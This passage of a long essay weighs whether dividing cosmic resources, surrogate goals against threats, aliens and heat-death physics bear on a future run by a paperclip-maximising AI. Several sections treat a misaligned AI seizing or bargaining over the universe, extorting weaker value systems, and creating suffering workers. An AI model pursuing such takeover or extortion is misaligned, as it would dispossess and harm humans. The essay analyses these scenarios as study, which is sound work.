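The last arrangement can appeal to both groups even if one is much stronger. If the local group has a probability *p* of winning a fight, the expansive group can expect 1 − *p* from fighting and 0.999 from sharing, so it does better by sharing whenever *p* is above one in 1,000. With 100 million galaxies, that threshold falls to one in 100 million. If fighting destroyed resources, sharing would be even more attractive.

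Sharing achieves much less between two expansive groups. If one wants only bliss and the other only wisdom, giving them 500 galaxies each gets both 50% of what they want, which is what they could expect from a fair coin toss for all 1,000. They might do better by filling every galaxy with beings who are both blissful and wise. If each group thought such a galaxy 90% as good as its ideal, both would get 90%. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such combinations will usually be available, because the most efficient way to produce one thing is unlikely to be an efficient way to produce another. Similar views can be especially hard to combine. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods may have less to trade with each other than with someone who mainly wants to protect nature.

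An agreement reached early could also satisfy more people than one reached after everyone has become rich. People today might settle for health, comfort and a modest share of space. Once they are extremely rich and have all that, their remaining desires may be ones that no amount of resources can satisfy. Forethought's essay mentions people who might want as many galaxies as possible as collector's items, or more and more shrines to themselves.

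Dividing the galaxies might also settle part of the dispute with successionists. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts Faggella's hope for a worthy successor with a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must have recognisably human values. It suggests that the two sides might be able to compromise. People who want only a lasting home for humanity would lose little by letting successors have the distant galaxies, though those who want human values everywhere would lose a great deal.

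### An optimiser that does not reciprocate

A paperclip maximiser that was certain to win would have no reason to leave humans any galaxies. In the example, *p* would be zero, and only an agent that cared about the local group would share. Our niceness would therefore protect groups weaker than us, but not us from a stronger machine that lacked it.

A machine that kills people and takes their property violates the boundaries Carlsmith's view is meant to protect, so people may use force against it that they couldn't use against a rival that merely has odd tastes. He says liberal societies need hard power to defend themselves. He also thinks humans and AIs may have roughly comparable power during important stages on the way to advanced AI. During those stages, AIs with different values might prefer a guaranteed share of the future to a risky attempt to take all of it.

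The machine would have to keep its promise even after it became much stronger. If humans wanted only one galaxy and had a 30% chance of winning a fight, they should accept the deal only if they thought the machine was more than 30% likely to honour it. Forethought suggests in an essay that superintelligence could make contracts impossible to break, but nobody yet knows how to write one that would bind a superintelligence. The deal would also have to bind the machine's probes, since the colonists who expand fastest claim the most stars.

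### Threats

Sharing also gives groups a reason to make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his galaxies. Bob must then either give up resources he would have used well or risk her carrying out the threat.

Some value systems are much better placed to use extortion than others. A paperclip maximiser could threaten a utilitarian with vast suffering, which may be far worse than nothing. The utilitarian could only threaten to reduce the number of paperclips, which can't fall below zero. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

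Threats that are carried out could do great damage even if they were rare. Suppose a share *t* of all resources goes into carrying out threats and the rest is used well. Suppose also that a unit of resources used for harm is *k* times as bad as a unit used well is good. If a future in which all resources are used well is worth 1, this one is worth (1 − *t*) − *kt*. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the case where *t* is 1%. If *k* is 1, the future is worth 0.98. If *k* is 100, it is worth −0.01, slightly worse than an empty universe.

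A law against threats would help if everyone could agree on it and enforce it. Existing laws forbid blackmail and threats of violence, but they don't cover every threat that could destroy value, and it is hard to say where pressure becomes extortion. For example, Bob may legally ask Alice for money by telling her how sad he will be without it, even if that distresses her.

Another approach is to make threats less harmful when someone carries them out. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a person gives an AI agent to draw threats away from what the person cares about. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his agent withdraws from a market. Bob can make the agent care just as much about stopping the rival from burning $100. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, and is just as likely to get its way. If the agent refuses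 and the rival burns the money, Bob isn't harmed.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested this with language models in 101 scenarios. They wanted each model to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to the equivalent ordinary threat. Instructing the models to do so worked poorly. Training a model on examples and splitting the task into three prompts both worked much better, and about equally well. In the split version, the model spotted a surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and then responded to the translation without seeing the original. Splitting the task had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour.

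A surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, since the threatener is as likely to get what it wants as before. The threatener also has to believe that the agent really has the goal, and has no reason to choose the harmless threat if both work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that the agent could provide a reason by giving in slightly less often to ordinary threats. In the case of galaxies, the best result would be that groups threatened to waste resources instead of threatening to create suffering. That would make *k* zero, and wasting the 1% of resources in the example would lose only 1% of the value.

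### What sharing costs if one view is right

If one view about value is correct, giving resources to groups that hold other views may waste some of them. The loss depends on how much value extra resources would add. Suppose ten groups share the universe equally, only one is right, and what the others build is worth nothing. Sharing still achieves all the possible value if one galaxy is enough for that, but only 10% of it if every galaxy adds the same amount.

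Sharing can lose 90% of the value, but the usual alternative is a struggle that one group wins. If each of the ten groups has an equal chance, the correct one wins 10% of the time, so the expected value is also 10%. On average, sharing therefore does equally well if the correct view is expansive, and ten times better if it is easily satisfied. Sharing does worse only if the correct view has more than a 10% chance of winning the struggle. Each group may believe that its own view is correct and likely to win, but at least nine of the ten are wrong.

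The correct view might start with influence out of proportion to its number of supporters. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists could be about ten times as common among people with expansive preferences as among people in general, because few others care what happens on a cosmic scale. They also think wealth and careful reflection could make other people's preferences more expansive, which would reduce that advantage. Because of arguments like these, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from under 1% of the best achievable to between 5% and 10%.

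The estimate would be lower if sharing failed. If a few people held all the power, the correct view might have no supporters among them. A majority could also forbid what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this with how most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs and MDMA, which a hedonist might count among the best things money can buy.

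Even if everyone respected everyone else's boundaries, the future could still be bleak. Carlsmith accepts that people might obey every law and keep every agreement in a world that had lost love, joy and even consciousness. He thinks that unless the universe happens to favour those things, they will last only if agents who care about them have enough power to preserve them.

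## Whether a universe of paperclips is better than an empty one

Suppose that no agent who cares about love or joy is left, and the only choice is whether a paperclip maximiser survives. In the LessWrong discussion *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, a user called DataPacRat offered a choice between all life dying except a thinking paperclip maximiser and the machine dying too.

Whether someone prefers a universe of paperclips to an empty one depends on what they value. People who value intelligence for its own sake should keep the machine, since it would be the only intelligence left. One participant would keep it because it would solve hard problems in physics and engineering that they would have liked humanity's descendants to solve. People who value welfare should keep it only if its existence is good for the machine or for other minds it creates. People who value only human ends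 have no reason to keep it, except perhaps as a memorial. Some participants thought the machine was better than nothing, some thought it was worse, and some saw no difference.

DataPacRat also asked whether people would rather keep the machine or a single bacterium, then a population of trilobites (extinct sea animals), then a population of australopithecines (early relatives of humans). The point at which someone stops preferring the machine roughly shows how much they value it. One participant put that point between the trilobites and the australopithecines.

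Participants in the discussion also compared two dead planets that look the same, one of which has copies of every museum and library on Earth buried deep inside, where nobody will ever find them. One participant would pick that planet if it cost nothing, but not if it cost five dollars, and another saw no extra value in it. If things are worth so little without minds to appreciate them, paperclips are worth hardly anything either, and the machine's value has to come from its mental life.

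One participant was tempted to let the machine die because enough paperclip maximisers might outweigh a person. If each is worth even a billionth of a human life, two billion of them are worth more than one life. But this follows only if values add up without limit. Someone could hold that a good human life outweighs any number of such machines, and that the machines' value matters only when comparing futures without people.

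### What theories of welfare imply

Another participant suggested that a paperclip maximiser might do fairly well on several theories of what makes a life go well, so anyone unsure which theory is right should give it some credit. Each theory favours the machine only if a different condition holds, and each can also count against it.

| Theory | The machine's existence is good if | It is bad if |
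|---|---|---|
| Desire theories: a life goes well if desires come true | Its goal counts as a desire, and each paperclip helps to satisfy it | Unmet desires count against it, and it always wants more |
| Hedonism: only pleasure and pain matter | It is conscious and enjoys its existence overall | It is conscious and suffers overall |
| Objective lists: knowledge, friendship and similar things are good for anyone | Knowledge counts even without friendship or pleasure | The list also includes evils, such as isolation or a pointless life |
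| Perfectionism: achievement and the use of one's abilities are good | Great engineering counts even when its purpose is worthless | Spending great abilities on a worthless purpose counts as a failure |

Desire theories look the most favourable, but it is hard to tell from them when the machine is satisfied. Suppose its utility function is *N*, the number of paperclips. Subtracting 10^50 from this function lowers every outcome's score, and therefore every action's expected score, by the same amount, so the machine makes the same choices. With 10^40 paperclips, the original function gives a huge positive number and the new one a huge negative number. The machine's behaviour doesn't show which function measures how well its life is going.

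A desire theorist therefore has to decide what counts as zero welfare. If every paperclip satisfies a desire, the machine does extremely well. If its welfare depends on how far it falls short of what it wants, it does badly, because it wants as many paperclips as possible. One participant pointed out that it might convert everything within reach and still want to convert regions it could never get to. On this second version of the theory, Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips is much better off, since it has almost certainly got everything it wanted.

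Greenblatt, who thinks a paperclip universe might have some small value, has described other ways desires could go unmet. The machine might build workers that want something else and force them to make paperclips. Or all the machines might be replicators that want to make as many copies of themselves as possible. Once their population stops growing, each makes on average only one surviving copy, so nearly all of them fail to get what they want. There might also be very few minds to satisfy, since most of the work of building factories and bending wire might need nothing smarter than a honeybee.

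Some people deny that getting what it wants could make the machine's life good. One participant compared the machine to a cow that wants to be eaten, arguing that the cow's consent makes eating it less bad but that creating it is still repugnant. Another replied that this was like refusing to buy friends strawberry ice cream because you prefer chocolate. The first answered that a better comparison was a friend who asks for cocaine. They disagree about whose standards decide whether a life is worth living. A desire theorist has to judge a life by the desires of whoever is living it, at least when those desires harm nobody.

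### Whether having a goal means having any welfare

*Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to treating a satisfied goal as happiness. It describes an electrical switch with two positions, labelled "pleasure" and "pain". Hardly anyone would think the switch benefits from being moved to "pleasure". If the labels were swapped, the switch would be "suffering" in the position where it had been "happy", although its workings had not changed.

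Unlike the switch, a paperclip maximiser plans, learns and acts to get more paperclips, so its behaviour gives us a reason to say that it wants them, whatever labels its programmers used. But its behaviour shows only which outcomes it prefers, not what, if anything, it feels. A person who enjoys walking and a person who walks to ease back pain both choose to walk. Similarly, a machine that keeps making paperclips might be enjoying itself, relieving its distress or feeling nothing.

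The post's own solution is to value other minds to the extent that they resemble human ones. Its author admits that this has unpleasant results. If the standard is similarity to one's own mind, people in distant countries might count for slightly less than people nearby. A reader objected that a species without love or humour could use the same rule to dismiss us, and would be wrong to do so.

The reader also suggested a better use for similarity, as evidence of pleasure. When rats press a lever to stimulate their own brains, we have reason to think it feels good, because what happens in their brains resembles what happens in a happy human's. The pleasure would matter just as much if it were unlike ours. We would have much less evidence of this kind about a paperclip maximiser, since it would have no dopamine and might have no parts that corresponded to anything in a brain, so we are left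 unsure whether it feels anything.

### Value as a by-product and value as an aim

If some of its machinery turned out to be conscious and happy, a paperclip maximiser would create value without trying to. Christiano imagines an AI that wants to make some kind of object that happens to be conscious and have good experiences. He thinks that even then there would probably be too little value to matter morally, because nobody would be optimising for it.

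Greenblatt made a similar argument against Barnett, who had suggested in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that a civilisation of paperclip makers might enjoy its work. Barnett expects that even in a human-made future, efficiency will largely determine whether AIs are conscious, because companies will build conscious workers if those are the cheapest way to produce what customers want. The same would be true of a company whose customers wanted paperclips, so he sees no clear reason to expect human consumption to produce more consciousness as a by-product than an AI's consumption would.

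Greenblatt took this to mean that most of the value would lie in the lives of AIs at work. In the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett said he had worded it badly. He had meant to explain how AIs would become conscious, and he thought much of the value would come from what people and AIs consumed, including any pleasure AIs gave themselves.

This clarification narrows the dispute, because an AI that gives itself pleasure is aiming at welfare, even if only its own, while the paperclip maximiser doesn't aim at anyone's. If pleasure were what motivated it, it would have reason to look for the easiest source of pleasure, and might stop making paperclips. If it only wants paperclips, it will feel as much or as little pleasure as helps production. Greenblatt thinks current training methods are more likely to produce AIs that want certain outcomes than AIs that want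 certain experiences, which would make real AIs more like the one that only wants paperclips.

An optimiser might produce welfare as a by-product. To use invented numbers, suppose it has a million units of machinery, a share *c* of them are conscious, and the conscious units have average welfare *w*. Total welfare is then 1,000,000 × *c* × *w*. If someone designed the same machinery to maximise welfare, all of it would be conscious, with an average welfare of 100, for a total of 100 million.

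| Case | Conscious share | Average welfare | Total | Percentage of the 100 million possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| More of the machinery is conscious | 10% | 1 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| All of it is conscious | 100% | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Conscious units are as happy as possible | 1% | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Work is mildly unpleasant | 1% | −1 | −10,000 | −0.01% |
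| Work is very unpleasant, and more machinery is conscious | 10% | −10 | −1,000,000 | −1% |

Christiano and Greenblatt are right if deliberate design makes a big difference. Even if all the machinery were conscious, the total value would be only 1% of what was possible. Humans could match the starting case by devoting one ten-thousandth of their machinery to welfare, even if the rest created no value.

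Whether the paperclip universe is better than an empty one depends only on whether *w* is positive or negative, not on these percentages, because the total has the same sign as *w* for any conscious share above zero. *w* is also the number we know least about, because it depends on what it would be like to be a machine that nobody has built.

A tiny fraction of the possible value could still be an enormous amount. The fastest probes that Armstrong and Sandberg consider could reach about 4 billion galaxies. If each galaxy had 100 billion stars, and the optimiser kept one conscious mind near each star, there would be 4 × 10^20 minds, or about 50 billion times today's human population. If their lives were as good as ours, it would be strange to call such a universe worthless, even though nearly all of its potential value had been lost.

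However, once the optimiser had nothing else left to convert, it might turn its own factories and computers into paperclips. If its machinery ran for a billion years, while machinery designed for welfare could run for a trillion, every percentage in the table would be 1,000 times smaller. The optimiser might instead keep some computers running to count and guard the paperclips, as Bostrom's agent does with its 32 paperclips.

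### How the total could be negative

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor give a reason to think that *w* might be negative. They suggest that pain may be the simplest way to guide behaviour, since evolution produced it. A superintelligence that needed worker robots, or smaller programs to think for it, might give them the capacity for pain if that made them work best.

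Humans have reasons to limit suffering that a paperclip maximiser would lack. Sotala and Gloor point out that empathy evolved in creatures that had to live together, and a machine with no equals may have no use for it. If a design that made its workers suffer produced paperclips slightly faster, the machine would choose it. It would do so out of indifference to their suffering, not cruelty in the ordinary sense.

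How many of an optimiser's programs would suffer depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, an optimiser that ignored suffering could easily create it on a vast scale. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, as some philosophers think, most of the programs might not suffer.

Simulated minds might suffer too, not only workers. An optimiser that expected to meet aliens might simulate them to predict what they would do, and the simulated aliens might suffer if the simulations were detailed enough. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought paperclip maximisers were worse than nothing partly because they might run simulations of their ancestors.

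There are several reasons to doubt that the total would be negative. Evolution had to work with existing nervous systems, whereas a superintelligence could design its workers from scratch. As Shah argued, a designer can correct a program from outside, without the program having to feel its mistakes. Pain also distracts animals and can make them give up. If paperclip factories need little intelligence to run, there may be few workers that could feel anything.

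Greenblatt adds that unintended suffering is likely to be much less intense than the worst suffering a computer could produce. This is Christiano's argument applied to pain, and it is a good reason not to expect the worst possible outcome. But the same argument applies equally to unintended pleasure, so although the total is probably closer to zero than it could be, we can't infer from this whether it is positive or negative.

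A small amount of intense suffering could make a universe of paperclips worse than an empty one. If workers spent 90% of their time at a welfare of 1 and 10% at −10, their average would be 0.9 − 1, or −0.1. For people who think suffering matters more than happiness, even less suffering would make the total negative. Wei Dai gives some weight to that view, which is partly why his best guess is that a universe under a misaligned AI would be worse than nothing, though he is very uncertain.

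The philosopher David Benatar takes a more extreme position, arguing that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. An empty universe would then be better than any universe with pain in it, however much pleasure it also had. This supports letting the machine die if it can feel pain, but it would equally support an empty universe over nearly any human-made future. People who reject the argument when it is applied to humans can't consistently use it against paperclips.

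### Life that might arise again

So far, the comparison has assumed that the empty universe stays empty. One participant in the LessWrong discussion gave three answers, depending on whether and how life could arise again. If life could arise again, they would let the machine die, since the machine would probably prevent this. If life couldn't arise again naturally, they would keep the machine, because an error in it might eventually produce something like life. If life couldn't arise again by any route, they would let the machine die and spare the stars and planets it would otherwise turn into paperclips.

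The hope that the machine will change is a weak reason to keep it, because a competent optimiser would protect its goal with backups and error correction. The case for leaving room for new life depends on what survives. If vertebrates were still alive, intelligence might return fairly soon, because they have recovered from every mass extinction since they first moved onto land about 370 million years ago, and one of their lines produced humans in that time.

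In DataPacRat's thought experiment, everything dies, including bacteria. Life on Earth would have to start again from chemistry, and last time it took roughly 4 billion years for humans to appear. The Sun is slowly brightening and will probably make the Earth too hot for life in a billion years or so. If life needed as long again, it would run out of time well before anything like humans evolved. New intelligent life would be much more likely to come from elsewhere.

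### Aliens who might use the space

Robin Hanson and colleagues estimated how common expanding aliens are in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Many stars will shine for far longer than the universe has existed, so if life can evolve around them, most intelligent species should appear much later than we did. Hanson and colleagues explain why we appeared so early by supposing that expanding civilisations take over space and stop new ones from evolving there, so any species that evolves naturally has to do so before the space is full.

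They fitted this model to the history of life on Earth and to the fact that we see no such civilisations in the sky. They estimated that expanding civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Humans might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years if they expanded too.

If nobody left Earth, aliens could take the space instead. If their frontier and ours would have advanced at the same speed and met after *T* years, theirs would reach Earth after about 2*T* years, ignoring the expansion of space. On these estimates, that would be 400 million to 4 billion years from now, when many of the smaller stars would still have most of their fuel. A paperclip maximiser from Earth would have turned much of that region into paperclips long before then.

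The estimate assumes that aliens explain why we are early. If planets around small, long-lived stars rarely support life, we may not be early, and expanding civilisations could be much rarer than the model implies.

Maxime Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) asks how much humanity's absence would matter if aliens could make up for it. Riché's first hypothesis is that space-faring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity becomes one. The second is that a human civilisation would produce about as much value from its resources as other space-faring civilisations would. If both are true, preventing human extinction matters less than people usually think, and making sure a human civilisation has good values matters more.

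Riché has put numbers on both hypotheses. According to the title of a post he cites in support of the first, other civilisations would recover at least 84% of the resources humans would have used. For the second, he guesses that they would produce 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources. Multiplying the two percentages gives a future worth 80% to 83% as much as the human-made one. On these estimates, letting the paperclip maximiser escape would be better than an empty Earth only if the paperclip universe were worth at least four-fifths as much as a human-made one.

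These numbers are much less certain than they look. Riché says his guess of 95% to 99% comes partly from being too uncertain about what any civilisation would do to distinguish between them. That uncertainty is a reason to expect the same from humans and aliens, but it isn't evidence that they would turn out alike. He also says the 84% assumes evidential decision theory, which treats your own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Under that theory, a choice has the most influence in universes with many civilisations like ours, where others are also most likely to use the resources we don't.

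A critic of Riché's comparison pointed out that people can change the value of the human future but not that of the alien one, so it isn't obvious whether to compare the aliens with humanity as it is or as it could become. Riché answered that this hardly matters if people can change the value by less than 1%, but that it could matter a lot to people choosing the values of the first superintelligence. In their case, the human-made future might be far better than his ratio implies.

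The alien alternative counts against the paperclip maximiser even with numbers much lower than Riché's. If aliens would use only a thousandth of the space, with results a tenth as good as the best possible, the empty option would be worth 0.01% of the maximum, the same as the starting case in the table. It also makes little difference if most aliens lose control to optimisers of their own. If nine in ten did, and those optimisers created nothing of value, Riché's 80% would fall to 8%, which is still 800 times the starting case.

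Aliens' goals are not drawn at random from all possible goals, as a badly designed machine's might be. Riché argues that other civilisations also have to evolve and have some chance of giving their AIs good values, so we should expect them to do about as well as humans unless we have evidence that humans are unusual. He doesn't extend this to a misaligned AI, because its makers have already failed to give it good values. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* concludes that if aliens would use the space fairly well, stopping a misaligned AI from spreading into it becomes more important.

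Greenblatt has ranked the outcomes in much the same way, from best to worst:

1. Humans, or successors they choose, control the resources.
2. No civilisation from Earth spreads into space, and aliens may use the resources instead.
3. A misaligned AI controls the resources.
4. Nobody ever makes much use of them.

He thinks the second is only somewhat better than the third, but that the third is considerably better than the fourth. So he would rather the machine died if aliens might exist, but would keep it if the universe would otherwise stay empty forever.

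Greenblatt attributes about half of the value he sees in a misaligned AI to acausal trade, so his estimate would still be positive without it. Acausal trade is cooperation between civilisations that can never communicate, in which each does some of what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. A paperclip maximiser might build something humans would have valued in return for another civilisation making paperclips in a distant region. But nobody knows whether such trade is possible. Dai thinks it could make matters worse, because the machine might also manipulate weaker minds elsewhere or compete there with civilisations that have better values.

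Preferring aliens to the machine also requires a view about whose goals count. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* suggests that if humans value some things only because humans happen to like them, an impartial person should also value what aliens happen to like. The same reasoning seems to apply to paperclips, since the machine pursues them at least as strongly as any alien pursues its songs or temples. An impartial person therefore needs another reason to favour the aliens, such as that they would probably feel something when they got what they wanted.

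## Heat death and how much can be done before it

Aliens, humans and paperclip maximisers would all eventually run out of usable energy. Engines, living cells and computers need physical differences to run, such as the temperature difference between a star and cold space, and running them evens those differences out. Heat death is the state in which no such differences remain.

### The second law of thermodynamics

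Suppose two identical blocks of metal are at 400 and 100 kelvin. An ideal engine could run on the heat flowing between them until both reached √(400 × 100), or 200 kelvin. By then it would have turned a fifth of their heat into work. If the blocks touched instead, both would settle at 250 kelvin and do no work. All the energy would remain, but no engine could use it without something colder to send heat to.

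Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system almost never falls. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same from outside. The reason for the law is statistical. If 100 gas molecules move around a box at random, the chance of finding them all in the left half is about one in 10^30, because so few arrangements put them there. A refrigerator lowers the entropy of its contents only by raising the entropy of the kitchen by at least as much.

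The Sun's surface is at about 5,800 kelvin and the space around it is at about 2.7, so machines can still extract a great deal of work from the difference. But every star is consuming its fuel, and nothing replaces the temperature differences that stars and machines use up.

### When the sources of energy run out

In *A Dying Universe*, Adams and Laughlin (1997) worked out a timetable, assuming the laws of physics stay the same. The dates are so far off that it makes no difference whether we count from now or from the Big Bang.

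| Years | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10^10 to 10^15 | Stars burn out |
| 10^15 to 10^25 | Galaxies break up |
| 10^30 to 10^40 | Protons decay, if they decay at all |
| 10^60 to 10^100 | Black holes evaporate |

The lightest stars last longest. A star's lifetime is roughly 10^10 years × *M*^(−*α*), where *M* is its mass compared with the Sun's and *α* is between 3 and 4 for light stars. If *α* is 3, a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass lasts about 10 trillion years. About 80% of all stars ever formed have hardly begun to age. The gas that makes new stars will run out after 1 to 10 trillion years, but collisions between brown dwarfs, which are too light to burn hydrogen, will still occasionally produce a star.

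After that, galaxies consist mainly of dead stars. Most are white dwarfs, the cores that stars like the Sun leave behind, and some are much denser neutron stars. Near misses between stars gradually throw most of them out of the galaxy, while the rest drift towards large black holes. Black holes last longest because they lose mass only through Hawking radiation, a very faint glow that should come from the space around them.

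How long dead stars last is uncertain. Adams and Laughlin assumed that protons decay, which nobody has observed. If protons don't decay, an earlier estimate gives white dwarfs up to 10^1100 years. Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom (2024), in *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants*, reduce this to about 10^78 years. They argue that any strongly curved space produces particles much as the space around a black hole does, so dead stars slowly evaporate too. In their calculation, an object's lifetime is proportional to its density to the power −3/2. Neutron stars last about 10^68 years, and a heavy white dwarf, which is about 9 million times less dense, lasts about 26 billion times as long. Matter as dense as water would last about 10^90 years, which would also limit the life of any machine made of ordinary materials.

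In a 2024 comment, the physicists Ferreiro, Navarro-Salas and Pla challenged the approximation behind this work. Falcke and colleagues accept that it fails for particle creation in magnetic fields, but defend its use for gravity. The mathematical physicist John Baez made a more basic objection in a 2025 blog post, *Dead Stars Don't Radiate*. In standard theory, a gravitational field that doesn't change with time has a stable lowest-energy state, so a cold, dead star can't keep producing particles. Evaporation would also have to destroy protons. The estimate of 10^78 years is therefore disputed, and Falcke and colleagues themselves see little hope of ever testing the effect on a large object. The estimate matters little for how much work anyone can do, because a fully cooled white dwarf is no longer a source of heat.

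### The reachable universe

The expansion of the universe puts most of its energy out of reach long before that energy runs out. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how far anything leaving Earth could ever get. He uses the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space, accelerates the expansion. Distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years.

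On a map of the universe as it is today, a light ray moves more and more slowly, because space keeps expanding and each light year the ray covers corresponds to a shorter distance on the map. If distances already doubled every 12 billion years, the ray would never get further on the map than 12/ln 2, or about 17.3 billion light years. Ord's full calculation, which allows for the present rate of expansion, gives 16.5 billion. The region within that distance contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe. Nobody knows exactly how many galaxies there are, which is one reason Armstrong and Sandberg's count was lower. A ship that kept up a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of those 20 billion galaxies.

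The reachable region loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in 5 billion.

| Delay before leaving | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but about 55 galaxies |

The remaining 55 galaxies belong to the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way and is held together by gravity. After about 150 billion years, nothing that happens in one group of galaxies can affect another. Each group will still have trillions of years of starlight left, but no way to get more matter from outside.

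A civilisation may also be unable to use most of the matter it can reach. About 98% of that matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or thin gas between the galaxies. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. Dropping matter into a black hole would release about 5.7% of the matter's mass as light, so a civilisation that could do this safely would have far more energy than one that relied on starlight.

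### The least energy needed to erase a bit

A limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer discovered in 1961 partly determines how much thinking or computing the energy could support. A bit of memory can hold a 0 or a 1. Erasing it means resetting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one and the memory's entropy falls by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. By the second law, entropy somewhere else must rise by at least as much. Releasing heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*, so the computer has to release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat for each bit it erases.

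| Temperature of the surroundings | Least energy per bit erased | Bits erased per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 300 kelvin (a warm room) | 2.9 × 10^−21 joules | 3.5 × 10^20 |
| 3 kelvin (space today, roughly) | 2.9 × 10^−23 joules | 3.5 × 10^22 |
| 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin (space in the far future) | 2.6 × 10^−53 joules | 3.9 × 10^52 |

Falcke calculates that a black hole slightly heavier than the Sun would give off 2.7 × 10^−28 watts. At room temperature, that is enough to erase one bit about every four months.

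Cooling the computer with a refrigerator doesn't reduce the minimum total energy needed per bit, because that minimum depends on the temperature of the place where the heat ends up. An ideal refrigerator that moves heat from 3 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin uses 99 joules of work for every joule it removes, and all 100 joules end up in the room. The total energy needed per bit is therefore exactly what it would have been at room temperature.

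The limit applies only to erasing information. A computer could keep every intermediate result, copy out the answer, and then run the calculation backwards to return its memory to its starting state without erasing anything. In principle, this has no minimum energy requirement. But creating blank memory and correcting errors both involve erasing, so no machine can avoid this energy use entirely.

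### Whether a finite store of energy could support endless thought

In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life could go on forever using a finite amount of energy. He reasoned that a thought takes less energy when the thinker is colder. Suppose a mind uses half its remaining energy in each stage of its life, and halves its temperature between stages. Each stage uses half as much energy as the one before, but each thought also takes half as much, so every stage contains the same number of thoughts. There is no last stage, so the total number of thoughts has no limit.

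Dyson assumed that a mind at temperature *θ* thinks at a speed proportional to *θ* and produces heat at a rate proportional to *θ*², but can radiate heat at a maximum rate proportional to *θ*³. Below a certain temperature, it would therefore produce heat faster than it could radiate it. Dyson proposed that the mind hibernate, staying awake for a share of the time proportional to *θ*, so that its average heat output also becomes proportional to *θ*³.

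If the temperature falls with time as *t*^(−*α*), the mind's total thinking is the integral of *t*^(−2*α*), which grows without limit when *α* is at most 1/2. Its total energy use is the integral of *t*^(−3*α*), which stays finite when *α* is more than 1/3. Any *α* between 1/3 and 1/2, such as 0.4, therefore allows endless thought on a finite amount of energy. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as today's humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

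Dyson's argument came almost 20 years before astronomers discovered that the expansion is speeding up. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman (2000) showed that his scheme fails in such a universe. Constant dark energy creates a horizon, a distance beyond which nothing can ever return, and the horizon gives off radiation at a temperature of about 10^−30 kelvin. Once the mind is that cold, the energy needed for each thought stops falling. Each later stage then has half as many thoughts as the one before, so all the later stages together add only about as many thoughts as one more full stage. Ord's related objection is that schemes like Dyson's need structures that grow forever, while the horizon limits their size.

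Krauss and Starkman also thought the scheme would fail if the expansion didn't speed up. A hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, which uses energy. A machine of limited size also has a smallest energy step, so it can't keep running on ever smaller amounts. They concluded that endless material life is implausible in any universe, though they allowed that strong gravity might make it possible. Dyson replied in 2001 that their argument worked if life is digital, but that analogue life, which isn't made of separate steps, might still last forever in a universe whose expansion doesn't accelerate. Their case against endless thought is therefore strongest if dark energy is constant.

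### Whether it pays to wait for the cold

If the total is finite, a civilisation or an optimiser might still want to make it as large as possible. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) proposed that it should gather resources and then aestivate (sleep through a hot season) until the universe is colder. The background radiation left over from the Big Bang cools as space expands, and after about 1.4 trillion years it will be colder than the horizon's own radiation. Since the energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, each joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can now. They suggested that we might see no aliens because they are already aestivating.

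For example, if a civilisation could turn a supercluster (a large collection of galaxies) with a mass of 10^43 kilograms entirely into usable energy, and waited until the universe reached its lowest temperature, it could erase about 3.5 × 10^112 bits at the minimum energy of *kT* ln 2 per bit. At 3 kelvin, it could erase about 3 × 10^82.

The full gain depends on hardware that nobody knows how to build. Sandberg and colleagues note that below about 10^−8 kelvin, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does, so it might make sense to start computing after 270 billion years. The gain would then be a factor of about 300 million. Waiting also requires a civilisation to agree on the plan, protect its resources from rivals, and care about results that far ahead. The starlight that escaped in the meantime would be a minor loss if the civilisation could get energy from matter in other ways.

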